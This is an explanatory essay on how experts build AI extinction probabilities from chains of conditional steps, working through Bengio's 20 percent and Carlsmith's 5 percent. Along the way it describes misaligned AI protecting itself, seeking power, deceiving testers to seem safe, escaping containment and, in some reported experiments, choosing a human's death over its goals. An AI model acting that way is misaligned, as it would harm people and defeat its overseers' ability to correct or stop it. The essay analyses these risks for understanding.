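# Extinction probabilities built from chains of uncertain steps, and why a stated 20 percent is contested

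## What a chain of probabilities is and what a stated probability means

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) state the chance that it will destroy humanity as a percentage. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, put it at about 20 percent in 2023. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered such figures. Critics ask what such a number could be based on, since there are no past human extinctions to count. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has himself given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

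An estimator can answer critics by showing how they reached their number. In a chain estimate, they list the events that would have to happen in turn, judge how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Whether the result deserves more trust than a single overall guess depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the probability of a one-off event means.

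### Multiplying along a chain

The arithmetic starts from conditional probability, which is how likely an event is on the assumption that certain other events have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual definition as a ratio:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than zero.

A die lands on an odd number half the time and on 1 a sixth of the time, so the probability of a 1, given an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and repeating the move with a third event gives the chain rule:

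P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose a traveller has to change planes. Her first flight is late with probability 0.3. If it is late, she misses her connection with probability 0.5, and if she misses it, there is no later flight that day with probability 0.4. The probability that all three happen and she spends the night at the airport is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. In a thousand such trips, 300 begin with a late flight, 150 of those lead to a missed connection, and 60 of those leave her stranded.

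The multiplication rule is exact, so any error must come from the numbers, most easily from using probabilities that ignore the earlier steps. Suppose she never misses a connection when the first flight is punctual, so that she misses 15 percent of connections over all her trips. Suppose also that the chance of finding no later flight is only 10 percent at a randomly chosen hour, but 40 percent after a missed connection, because missed connections mostly happen in the evening. Someone who multiplied the overall figures would get 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.0045, less than a tenth of the right answer. The 15 percent already includes the 30 percent chance that the first flight is late, so multiplying by 0.3 counts that chance twice. Ignoring the earlier steps can also overstate her risk, for example if the airline holds its last plane for passengers from delayed flights and the figure used is for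 ordinary evenings.

She could also be stranded another way. Suppose the airline cancels the first flight with probability 0.02, and a cancellation leaves her without any connection that day half the time. The probability of being stranded this way is 0.01. A cancelled flight cannot also be late, so she cannot be stranded both ways, and the two probabilities add up to 0.07. When two events can happen together, we must subtract the probability of both from the sum. A die shows an odd number with probability 3/6 and a number below 4 with probability 3/6, but 1 and 3 are both odd and below 4, so the probability of one or the other is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6.

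An outcome is conjunctive if it needs all of several events, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Each of the traveller's routes to being stranded is conjunctive, but being stranded is itself disjunctive. A single chain therefore gives the probability of an outcome by one route only, and the true total can be no lower. An extra step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, while an extra route raises the total or leaves it unchanged. Estimates of AI risk use addition too. Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows that he added 15 percent for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7 percent for a later takeover by still smarter systems that the first ones build.

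### Frequency and credence

The traveller's 0.3 could come from the airline's records of how many past flights were late. On this reading, a probability is a frequency, meaning the share of cases in a reference class (past cases treated as similar enough to the new one) in which the event occurred. This reading has trouble with events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the frequency view, accepted this limitation and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

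Even where past cases exist, someone has to choose which ones to count. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 is a male, a non-smoker and a member of many other classes, and the frequency of reaching 80 differs between them. For human extinction, the frequency is zero if the cases are past centuries of human history and close to one if they are all the species that have ever lived.

The other reading takes a probability to be a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates it with a coin that has already landed and lies hidden under someone's hand. The outcome is settled, so "50 percent heads" describes the ignorance of a person who has not looked. Philosophers have traditionally measured credences by bets. A person with a credence of 0.2 in an event would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 pence, a ticket that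 pays one pound if the event happens. This method works poorly for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. To avoid this problem, later writers identify the credence with the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

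A figure for the extinction of humanity by AI can therefore only be a credence. Some philosophers, however, hold that even a single event can have an objective probability, because a physical set-up has a propensity, a built-in tendency of a certain strength to produce an outcome. This idea is most plausible for the decay of a radium atom, which follows a known physical law. Nobody has a comparable law for civilisations, and an estimator who believed in such a propensity would still have only her own degree of belief about its size.

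The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine how likely an event is, but only restricts how a person's various probabilities may relate to each other. Two people who know different things can both obey every rule and still disagree. The critics are right that multiplying the probabilities in a chain adds no knowledge of the world. But a chain can break a question about which most people have only a vague feeling into smaller questions that somebody may know something about, and let a reader see which of the answers she rejects.

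### Grading a credence

Even if a credence is only a belief, a forecaster's credences can be checked against outcomes over many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events given those probabilities occur. A weather forecaster who announces a 20 percent chance of rain on fifty mornings is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about ten of those days, but not if it rains on twenty-five.

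Calibration on its own is a weak test. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probability forecasts once the outcome is known, also reward forecasts that separate the two. The most common, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. One who says 90 percent before every wet day and 10 percent before every dry day scores 0.01, even though her calibration is slightly off, since it rained every time she said 90 percent.

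Neither test is much use for extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, a forecaster who said 20 percent scores 0.04 and one who said 1 percent scores 0.0001. The second score is better, but an event with a true probability of 20 percent fails to happen four times in five, so a single survival is only weak evidence for the second forecast over the first. An estimator can point to her record on other questions, or to the early steps of her chain, some of which may come true or fail within a few years, but neither tests the final number.

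### Which event, by when, and on what conditions

A stated probability must also specify the event it refers to. Extinction means that no human beings remain. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it also covers a future in which people survive under a tyranny that never ends. "Catastrophe" alone is a looser term. The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's population, was a catastrophe but, as things turned out, not an existential one.

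In public, most people arguing about this use p(doom) instead of these terms. It is an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the term as extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", which leaves open what counts as similar.

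Christiano's estimates can differ greatly depending on the event. Besides the 22 percent for an AI takeover, he gave 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, which is still short of extinction. He gave 46 percent for the much broader possibility that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Such distinctions are usually lost when estimates are quoted. On a podcast, he put the chance that AI takes over and much or most of humanity dies at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported the remark accurately in the text, but the headline gave only the upper end of the range and replaced "takeover" with "apocalypse".

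A stated probability of extinction needs a date as well as an event. If the risk is the same every year, 20 percent over a century is a little over 2 percent in the first decade. Someone who says 20 percent without a date could mean over a decade or over a century, and the risk in the first decade is about nine times higher if they mean a decade.

The condition attached to a probability is easily dropped when the number is reported. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Asking for a conditional probability is legitimate, but the answer is only one factor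 in a chain. If a researcher thinks such a machine has a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and would bring a 10 percent risk of extinction if it did, she puts the risk from that source at 5 percent, and a newspaper that reports it as 10 percent doubles her estimate.

The If Anyone Builds It page quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that the existential risk is more than 50 percent, while journalists usually report his estimate as 10 to 20 percent. The higher figure is his own impression, and the lower one is his estimate after allowing for the opinions of others.

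### The conjunction fallacy

An estimator who has fixed the event, the date and the conditions still has to judge the steps, and people judge sequences of events badly. A error well studied by psychologists is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more probable than B alone. "A and B" can never be more probable, because every case of both is also a case of B.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a congress on forecasting in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for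 the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion made the story more believable to the forecasters, although adding an event to a prediction cannot raise its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Conjunction Fallacy* that misreading cannot explain the result, because each group saw only one of the statements and had no reason to take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

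This is an error and not merely an odd opinion, because one person who held both figures as credences would accept bets that lose money whatever happens. She would pay 47 pence for a ticket worth £100 if the invasion and the suspension both happened, and she would sell for 14 pence a ticket worth £100 if the suspension happened. These trades would leave her 33 pence down. If both events occur, the two £100 payments cancel. If the suspension happens without an invasion, she also owes £100. If there is no suspension, neither ticket pays out.

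Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the mistake comes from confusing two of the quantities in the chain rule. People more naturally ask how likely a rupture would be given an invasion than how likely both are, and the higher conditional figure then raises their estimate for the pair. Expertise does little to prevent the mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank by likelihood the symptoms a patient with a given diagnosis might have, on average 91 percent of the rankings placed a rare symptom together with a typical one above the rare symptom alone.

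Estimating the parts separately makes the error less common. In another of their experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. When asked only these two questions, 65 percent of the students made the error of giving the second group the higher figure. That share fell to 31 percent when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 percent when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it fell to 11 percent. Other psychologists have since suggested a different reason why counting helps, which is that counts leave less room for misunderstanding than the word "probability" does.

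This is evidence in favour of chains, since a chain makes the estimator put a figure on each part before she looks at the whole. It doesn't show that the figures will be right, and Tversky and Kahneman claim only "some protection" for the method. They also warn that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. An estimator who follows one vivid route to disaster may multiply correctly along it and still overlook the others, which makes the total too low. Some critics also argue that splitting an estimate into steps itself lowers the answer.

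## How Yoshua Bengio reached 20 percent

In July 2023 Bengio told ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." *If Anyone Builds It* later included the remark in its list of expert opinions. ABC also reported two of the inputs behind the figure. Bengio gave a 50 percent probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent probability that AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Both inputs appear in a note to an earlier version of Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, a list of such estimates.

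These two inputs alone would give half of something above 50 percent, which is more than 25 percent, so another factor must have lowered the answer to 20. That factor was most likely the chance that people manage to defend themselves, the last step in a method Bengio had published three weeks earlier in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The FAQ is a long post on his website in which someone who sees no reason to worry questions someone who does.

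### The four statements

Bengio calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Before the dialogue starts, he asks readers to judge how likely four statements are. Slightly shortened, they are:

- A: Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
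- C: If A is true, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful goals its users did not intend, such as preserving itself at any cost.
- D: If A happens, and then B or C, we will be able to protect ourselves from catastrophe with existing defensive measures.

All four also assume that society makes no relevant change to its structure or its regulations. If PA, PB, PC and PD are the probabilities of the four statements, Bengio's estimate of the risk is

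PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle part of the formula is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, which is 1 minus the chance that neither does, (1 − PB) × (1 − PC). Either one is enough because malice and carelessness can each lead to disaster without the other. Multiplying PB by PC would count only the futures that contain both. D is the one hopeful statement of the four, so the formula uses 1 − PD, the probability that the defences fail.

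Most of the FAQ consists of arguments about how high these probabilities should be. On A, the sceptic compares AI research to climbing a mountain and finding another one behind it. Bengio concedes that there may be an unseen obstacle, but replies that companies are spending billions of dollars on the known ones. He had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 95 percent confidence.

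That range is compatible with the 50 percent ABC reported but does not imply it. If Bengio was thinking in ratios, the midpoint is ten years, which is double the lower end and half the upper end, and superhuman AI has an even chance of arriving by then. If he was thinking in plain years, the midpoint is twelve and a half, and a bell curve with the same 95 percent range puts only about 26 percent of the probability before year ten. ABC's input also concerned human-level AI, while A requires a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford, which is harder to achieve.

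On statement B, the sceptic asks why any sane person would ask a computer to destroy humanity. Bengio points to genocides and wars, and to Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that somebody had instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. His main point is that a few such people are enough. If a thousand organisations could each run a superhuman AI, and each had only a 0.1 percent chance of giving it a catastrophic order, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. The cost in statement A therefore matters, because more people could misuse a cheaper system.

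The case for C does not depend on anyone being malicious. The sceptic suggests that a superhuman AI would understand what we want, and Bengio answers that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. Corporations, for example, understand the law well enough to find loopholes. Developers train AI systems to score well on some measure of what people want, and a system that pursues that measure hard enough can end up doing something people don't want. Survival is also useful for almost any goal, so a system may come to protect itself even if nobody asked it to. Bengio accepts that an AI without goals, which only answered questions, could be safe. But Auto-GPT, a program that turned ChatGPT into an agent pursuing goals on its own, had already shown how easily users can make such an AI autonomous.

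Bengio argues against D that society developed its protections, such as those against crime, to deal with humans. Software is also easier to obtain than nuclear material, because anyone can download it. People might be unable to switch off a dangerous AI if it had copied itself, or unwilling to if they depended on it. The sceptic's best reply is that good AI systems could help to fight bad ones. Bengio agrees, but says we would probably need to know how to build safe ones first.

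### Values that give 20 percent

Bengio leaves readers to fill in the four probabilities, so the following values are a reconstruction. If PA is 0.5, PB is 0.6, PC is 0.5 and PD is 0.5, the chance of B or C is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. These values fit what ABC reported, since the chance of reaching the necessary AI is 50 percent and the chance that someone or something turns it against humanity is above 50 percent.

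Other values fit equally well. With PA at 0.5, the other two factors must multiply to 0.4. The defences must therefore fail almost 80 percent of the time if the chance of B or C is only just above 0.5, but only 40 percent of the time if B or C is certain. So the total and both reported inputs don't show whether Bengio expected humanity to defend itself successfully more often than not.

The total also depends heavily on the inputs, as three sets of values show:

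| | A happens | B or C happens | Defences fail | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower values | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 5 percent |
| Reconstruction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 percent |
| Higher values | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 44 percent |

The highest total in this table is about eight times the lowest, though it would be hard to call any single number unreasonable. No input differs by more than a factor of two and a half between the rows, but the differences all shift the total in the same direction, and they multiply. This is likely in practice, because someone optimistic about technology will tend to choose the more favorable value at every step.

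The four probabilities do not affect the total equally. Starting from the reconstruction, raising PA by 0.1 adds 4 percentage points, and lowering PD by 0.1 does the same. Raising PB by 0.1 adds only 1.25 points, because in many of the futures without a malicious user, a careless one causes the disaster anyway. Two people who disagree about how malicious people are may therefore reach similar totals, while a disagreement about the next ten years of AI research changes the total proportionally.

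Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) is correct only if, once superhuman AI exists, malicious use and careless use are independent of each other. They probably aren't, since wider access makes both more likely. If the two overlapped as much as possible, so that C happened only in futures where B did too, the chance of at least one would be 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the total would fall to 15 percent. Bengio claims only that his product measures the risk "approximately", and this error is smaller than the uncertainty about the inputs.

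### Bengio's reasons for using the method

Bengio recommends starting with better-defined events because catastrophes are hard to predict directly. He says he tried this on himself first. He also asks readers to answer the poll before and after the dialogue, so they can see whether the arguments changed their minds, and about which statement.

He does not claim to know the right values. He suggests polling experts and averaging the product over the range of their answers, and he stresses that the questions call for expertise in several fields, not only in AI. He had already polled some AI researchers, and took their answers to suggest a significant chance that the missing pieces of superhuman AI would be found within a decade. Such answers are most useful for estimating A. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how many people would order a massacre if they could, or of how well a health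 service would cope with an engineered virus, so people who study terrorism or biosecurity would be better placed to estimate B and D.

The sceptic in the FAQ objects that extinction scenarios are so uncertain that we should basically ignore them. Bengio replies that "unlikely" and "uncertain" mean different things. If a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks we should work on the details. He adds that the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability.

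This is a good answer to someone who wants to treat an unknown risk as zero, but it does not support 20 percent in particular, since someone who arrived at 5 or 44 percent could make the same argument.

### What the quoted figure leaves out

If the 20 percent came from this formula, it depends on a condition that people almost never mention when they quote it. Bengio describes the product as the risk in a status-quo scenario, in which we do not take the dangers seriously early enough. His estimate of the overall risk would also depend on how likely society is to react. Suppose there is an even chance that governments act in time, and that this would cut the risk from 20 to 4 percent. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 percent. The even chance and the 4 percent are invented for the example, but anyone who thinks regulation is possible and would help must arrive at an overall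 figure below 20 percent.

In a remark beside the formula, Bengio says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This holds if many independent users each pose the same small risk. In the reconstruction, cutting the number of users to a thousandth would lower the chance of B or C from 0.8 to about 0.0016, and the total from 20 percent to 0.04 percent, a reduction by a factor of 500. The users who kept their access, though, would probably be large companies and governments, which may be less likely than a random user to want a massacre but more likely to build the most autonomous systems. The benefit would therefore be more certain for B than for C.

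The word "existing" in statement D has a similar effect. It excludes any defence that people invent after the poll, including one invented because of warnings like Bengio's.

Bengio's 20 percent also covers more than extinction. He writes that the catastrophic harms he is concerned about include those in which "human rights and democracy are severely hurt", as well as those in which a large fraction of humanity dies. A dictatorship that used AI to crush its opponents for thirty years could count, even though humanity would survive. To get a probability of extinction, we would have to multiply by one more factor, the share of these catastrophes that leave no survivors. Bengio gives no value for that share, but if it were a tenth, the 20 percent would become 2 percent.

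Some omissions make the product too low. Only A has a date, so the product leaves out disasters caused by superhuman AI that arrives after year ten. It also leaves out disasters caused by weaker systems, even though Bengio says elsewhere in the FAQ that an AI need not surpass humans at everything to be a major threat. A group of forecasters worried about AI also gave 20 percent, but their figure covers all the years to 2100, so the two figures don't measure the same risk.

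The places where people now find the number omit most of this. The If Anyone Builds It list quotes Bengio's remark to ABC without the inputs, the time frame or any condition. In a footnote, the page criticises giving a single probability of doom and favours giving several, each assuming a different response by society. The FAQ's formula gives one of these, the probability if society does not respond, but readers cannot tell that from the list.

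Wikipedia's list once gave Bengio's p(doom) as 50 percent, based on the same two inputs from ABC. Whoever wrote the entry seems to have mistaken one of the inputs for the result. The entry has since been corrected to 20 percent.

### What Bengio has said since

Bengio's best-known later statement about probability sets a threshold for the total rather than for any single factor. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes him as saying that extinction, or even the destruction of democracies, would be so bad that a 1 percent chance is "not acceptable". Every row of the table above exceeds 1 percent, and a person who gave all three factors the same value would have to put each at about 0.2 to get below it. For someone who accepts the threshold, the dispute between 5 and 44 percent has little bearing on whether to act.

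In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on global problems, the host Rob Wiblin argued to Bengio that cutting a risk from 50 to 10 percent is worth four times as much as removing the last 10 points, so an easier but imperfect method might deserve priority over one that guarantees safety. Bengio answered that "in the logarithm domain, it's infinitely better" to reach zero, and that researchers should try both. Wiblin's arithmetic is right if the aim is to reduce the expected loss. Bengio's threshold works more like a legal safety limit, where a product can become much safer and still be too dangerous to sell.

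Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Bengio expected major risks from AI models in five to ten years, which is closest to A in the chain. He said that in some experiments, AI systems forced to choose between their goals and a human life might choose the human's death, which is relevant to C.

In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, thanks to his work at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025. Its researchers are developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. Bengio said he was now very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, which would lower PC. Such a system could also check the actions of other AIs. He told 80,000 Hours that it would estimate the probability that a proposed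 action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit chosen by society. That would raise PD, at least if D includes new defences.

Bengio gave Goldman no new percentage, but the reconstruction can be used to estimate the effect of such progress. If nobody ever built a misaligned AI, PC would be zero and the total would fall only from 20 to 15 percent, because people could still misuse AI on purpose. If checks by a Scientist AI also raised PD from 0.5 to 0.8, the total would fall to 6 percent. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", so he evidently does not regard B as solved. Setting PC to zero is optimistic, because C is true if anyone on Earth builds a dangerous system, and Bengio had warned in the FAQ that a recipe for safe AI is not enough if some people do not follow it. To get the full guarantees of his own recipe,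 companies would also have to train a new model from scratch, which is expensive.

By September 2026 his public statements were even more pessimistic. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, the kind of change that the FAQ's formula assumes will not happen. According to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*, he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that the events of that summer had shown that AIs have their own goals, against the intentions of the companies that build them, and can escape containment. He still believed that humanity could put safeguards in place in time.

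The goals concern C, and the escapes concern D because containment is one of the existing defences. In the reconstruction, raising PC from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the total only from 20 to 24 percent. If the escapes also led him to lower PD from 0.5 to 0.3, the two changes together would bring the total to about 34 percent.

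## Joseph Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. He gave a number for every step and reasons for each number, whereas Bengio published a formula and left readers to fill in the probabilities. Carlsmith's is still the most fully argued chain estimate of an AI catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

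This figure covers only cases in which AI systems take power over humanity that nobody meant them to have, while Bengio's also includes people deliberately ordering an AI to do something catastrophic. Carlsmith focuses on power because he thinks people could contain most other failures. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. An AI that pursues a goal might try to stop people from switching it off. Bengio argued that survival helps with almost any goal. The same is true of money and computing power, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. The whole chain depends on this idea, which is known as instrumental convergence.

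### The systems in question

The premises concern AI systems that combine three properties. One is advanced capability, which a system has if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The system need not match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller programs working together.

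Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't either, unless it does so to further its own objective.

A planning system has strategic awareness if its model of the world includes the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

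Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He deliberately sets a low bar, and some systems that meet it would pose little threat even in large numbers. The low bar makes it more likely that somebody will build an APS system but less likely that the system could overpower anyone, so a reader who prefers a higher bar has to change several of the probabilities together.

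He also distinguishes misaligned behaviour from ordinary mistakes, such as an AI losing its owner's money because it misjudged a share price. The behaviour would be misaligned if the AI lost the money because it was pursuing something other than the owner's profit.

### The premises and their probabilities

The table gives the six premises in shortened form. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities so far.

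| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways when deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
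| Damage: some deployed APS systems seek power in such ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

The 65 percent for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of progress in AI, based partly on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used a model based on comparisons with the human brain to estimate a probability of more than 65 percent for "transformative" AI by 2070. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated a 54 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. AI experts surveyed in 2017 estimated at least a 30 percent chance that machines would do every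 task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, but no more than a 10 percent chance that labour would be fully automated by then. Carlsmith gives the survey's numbers little weight because they are inconsistent. He would accept a figure somewhat below 65 percent, but regards anything under 10 percent as "weirdly confident".

His 80 percent for incentives comes mostly from the usefulness of planning. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all require someone to choose actions by their likely results. He also uses "incentives" broadly. If the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants a fire. So the premise also holds if nobody wants strategic awareness for its own sake but the cheapest way to train a capable system produces it.

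The other 20 percent allows for an economy that runs on specialised programs. One program might predict a company's earnings, another might propose plans, and a third might check whether a panel of judges would find those plans legal, while humans make some of the decisions. Carlsmith points out that such programs could together amount to an APS system even if no single program is one. But he is wary of his own intuition that a task requires planning, because people have often wrongly claimed that machines would need some human ability to do a task.

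Carlsmith gives the difficulty premise only 40 percent. Developers neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives a system acquires in training, so he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. But the premise concerns only the situations a system would actually meet. Developers can limit the system's abilities, give it short-term objectives and monitor its behavior, and training strongly against visible power-seeking may help a lot.

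A dangerous system must also look attractive enough to deploy. It might pretend to be safer than it is, but this would require it to care about what happens after its release and to avoid being caught. If the system doesn't deceive its testers, Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to reveal many of the problems. Some companies might still deploy it, because they overestimate their control over it or fear losing to a competitor.

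If dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, somebody will probably use them. Under those conditions, Carlsmith gives a 65 percent probability to damage of more than a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent a loss of that size. But many actors would have access to the technology, and the record on climate change makes him pessimistic about international cooperation.

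He returns to 40 percent for disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of the loss of all human power. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and governments survived that. Yet people who had failed to prevent the damage despite the warnings might also fail to stop it from growing.

Carlsmith admits that he has not thought much about the last premise. Some people believe that all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to share the right values, so a future run by AI might be good. He doubts this, because a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after learning what humans mean by "right". The premise does not require anyone to die, so his 5 percent, like Bengio's 20 percent, is not a probability of extinction.

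### How firm the 5 percent is

Carlsmith calls his estimate unstable. His central figure moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. With pessimistic values for every premise, the product rose to about 40 percent, and with optimistic ones it fell to 1 percent or less. He published numbers anyway because critics cannot tell from a phrase such as "significant risk" which step they disagree with.

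Carlsmith also has two doubts about the argument as a whole. The first is that the scenario seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. The second is that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both doubts when he chose the six probabilities, but concedes that this is hard.

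The product is also a lower bound, even for catastrophes of this type. Someone could build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so, or a system that lacks one of the three properties could seek power. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He also restates the argument with fewer premises, in case the number of steps had affected the answer.

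In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he didn't revise the individual premises. Modest increases in several premises could produce a change of this size. The product would have been 10 percent if he had raised feasibility from 65 to 74 percent, incentives from 80 to 91, difficulty from 40 to 46, damage from 65 to 74 and disempowerment from 40 to 46. Faster progress in AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because even certainty about feasibility and incentives would have brought the product only to 9.9 percent. Unless he had become nearly sure of both, he must have grown more pessimistic about a later premise or about catastrophes outside the chain.

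### When the early steps come true

The estimate rises as premises come true. Once somebody has built APS systems and the incentives to use them are plain, those two premises have a probability of 1, and the remaining four give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099. The risk has almost doubled, although nobody has learned anything about how hard it is to control such systems or how much damage they might do. A person who said 5 percent in 2021 could therefore say 10 percent afterwards without changing her view of the dangers.

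In an essay of May 2023, Carlsmith considered how anyone could see such an increase coming, since a person who expects to be more worried next year should arguably be more worried today. A consistent person can't expect their credence to rise on average, but it may well be more likely to rise than to fall. In his own chain, there is a 52 percent chance that feasibility and incentives both come true, which raises the total to 9.9 percent, and a 48 percent chance that at least one fails, which lowers it to zero. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 5.1 percent, the same as his original total.

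This also limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Carlsmith notes that nobody should see more than a 50 percent chance of their credence in something later doubling, or more than a 10 percent chance of it rising tenfold. His chain falls just within these limits, with a 52 percent chance of the credence slightly less than doubling.

Bad news may also come sooner than good news. Somebody could build an APS system in any year, but the prediction that nobody will do so by 2070 can't be confirmed until 2070 has passed. Even people whose estimates were right from the start may therefore grow more worried for years before they can relax.

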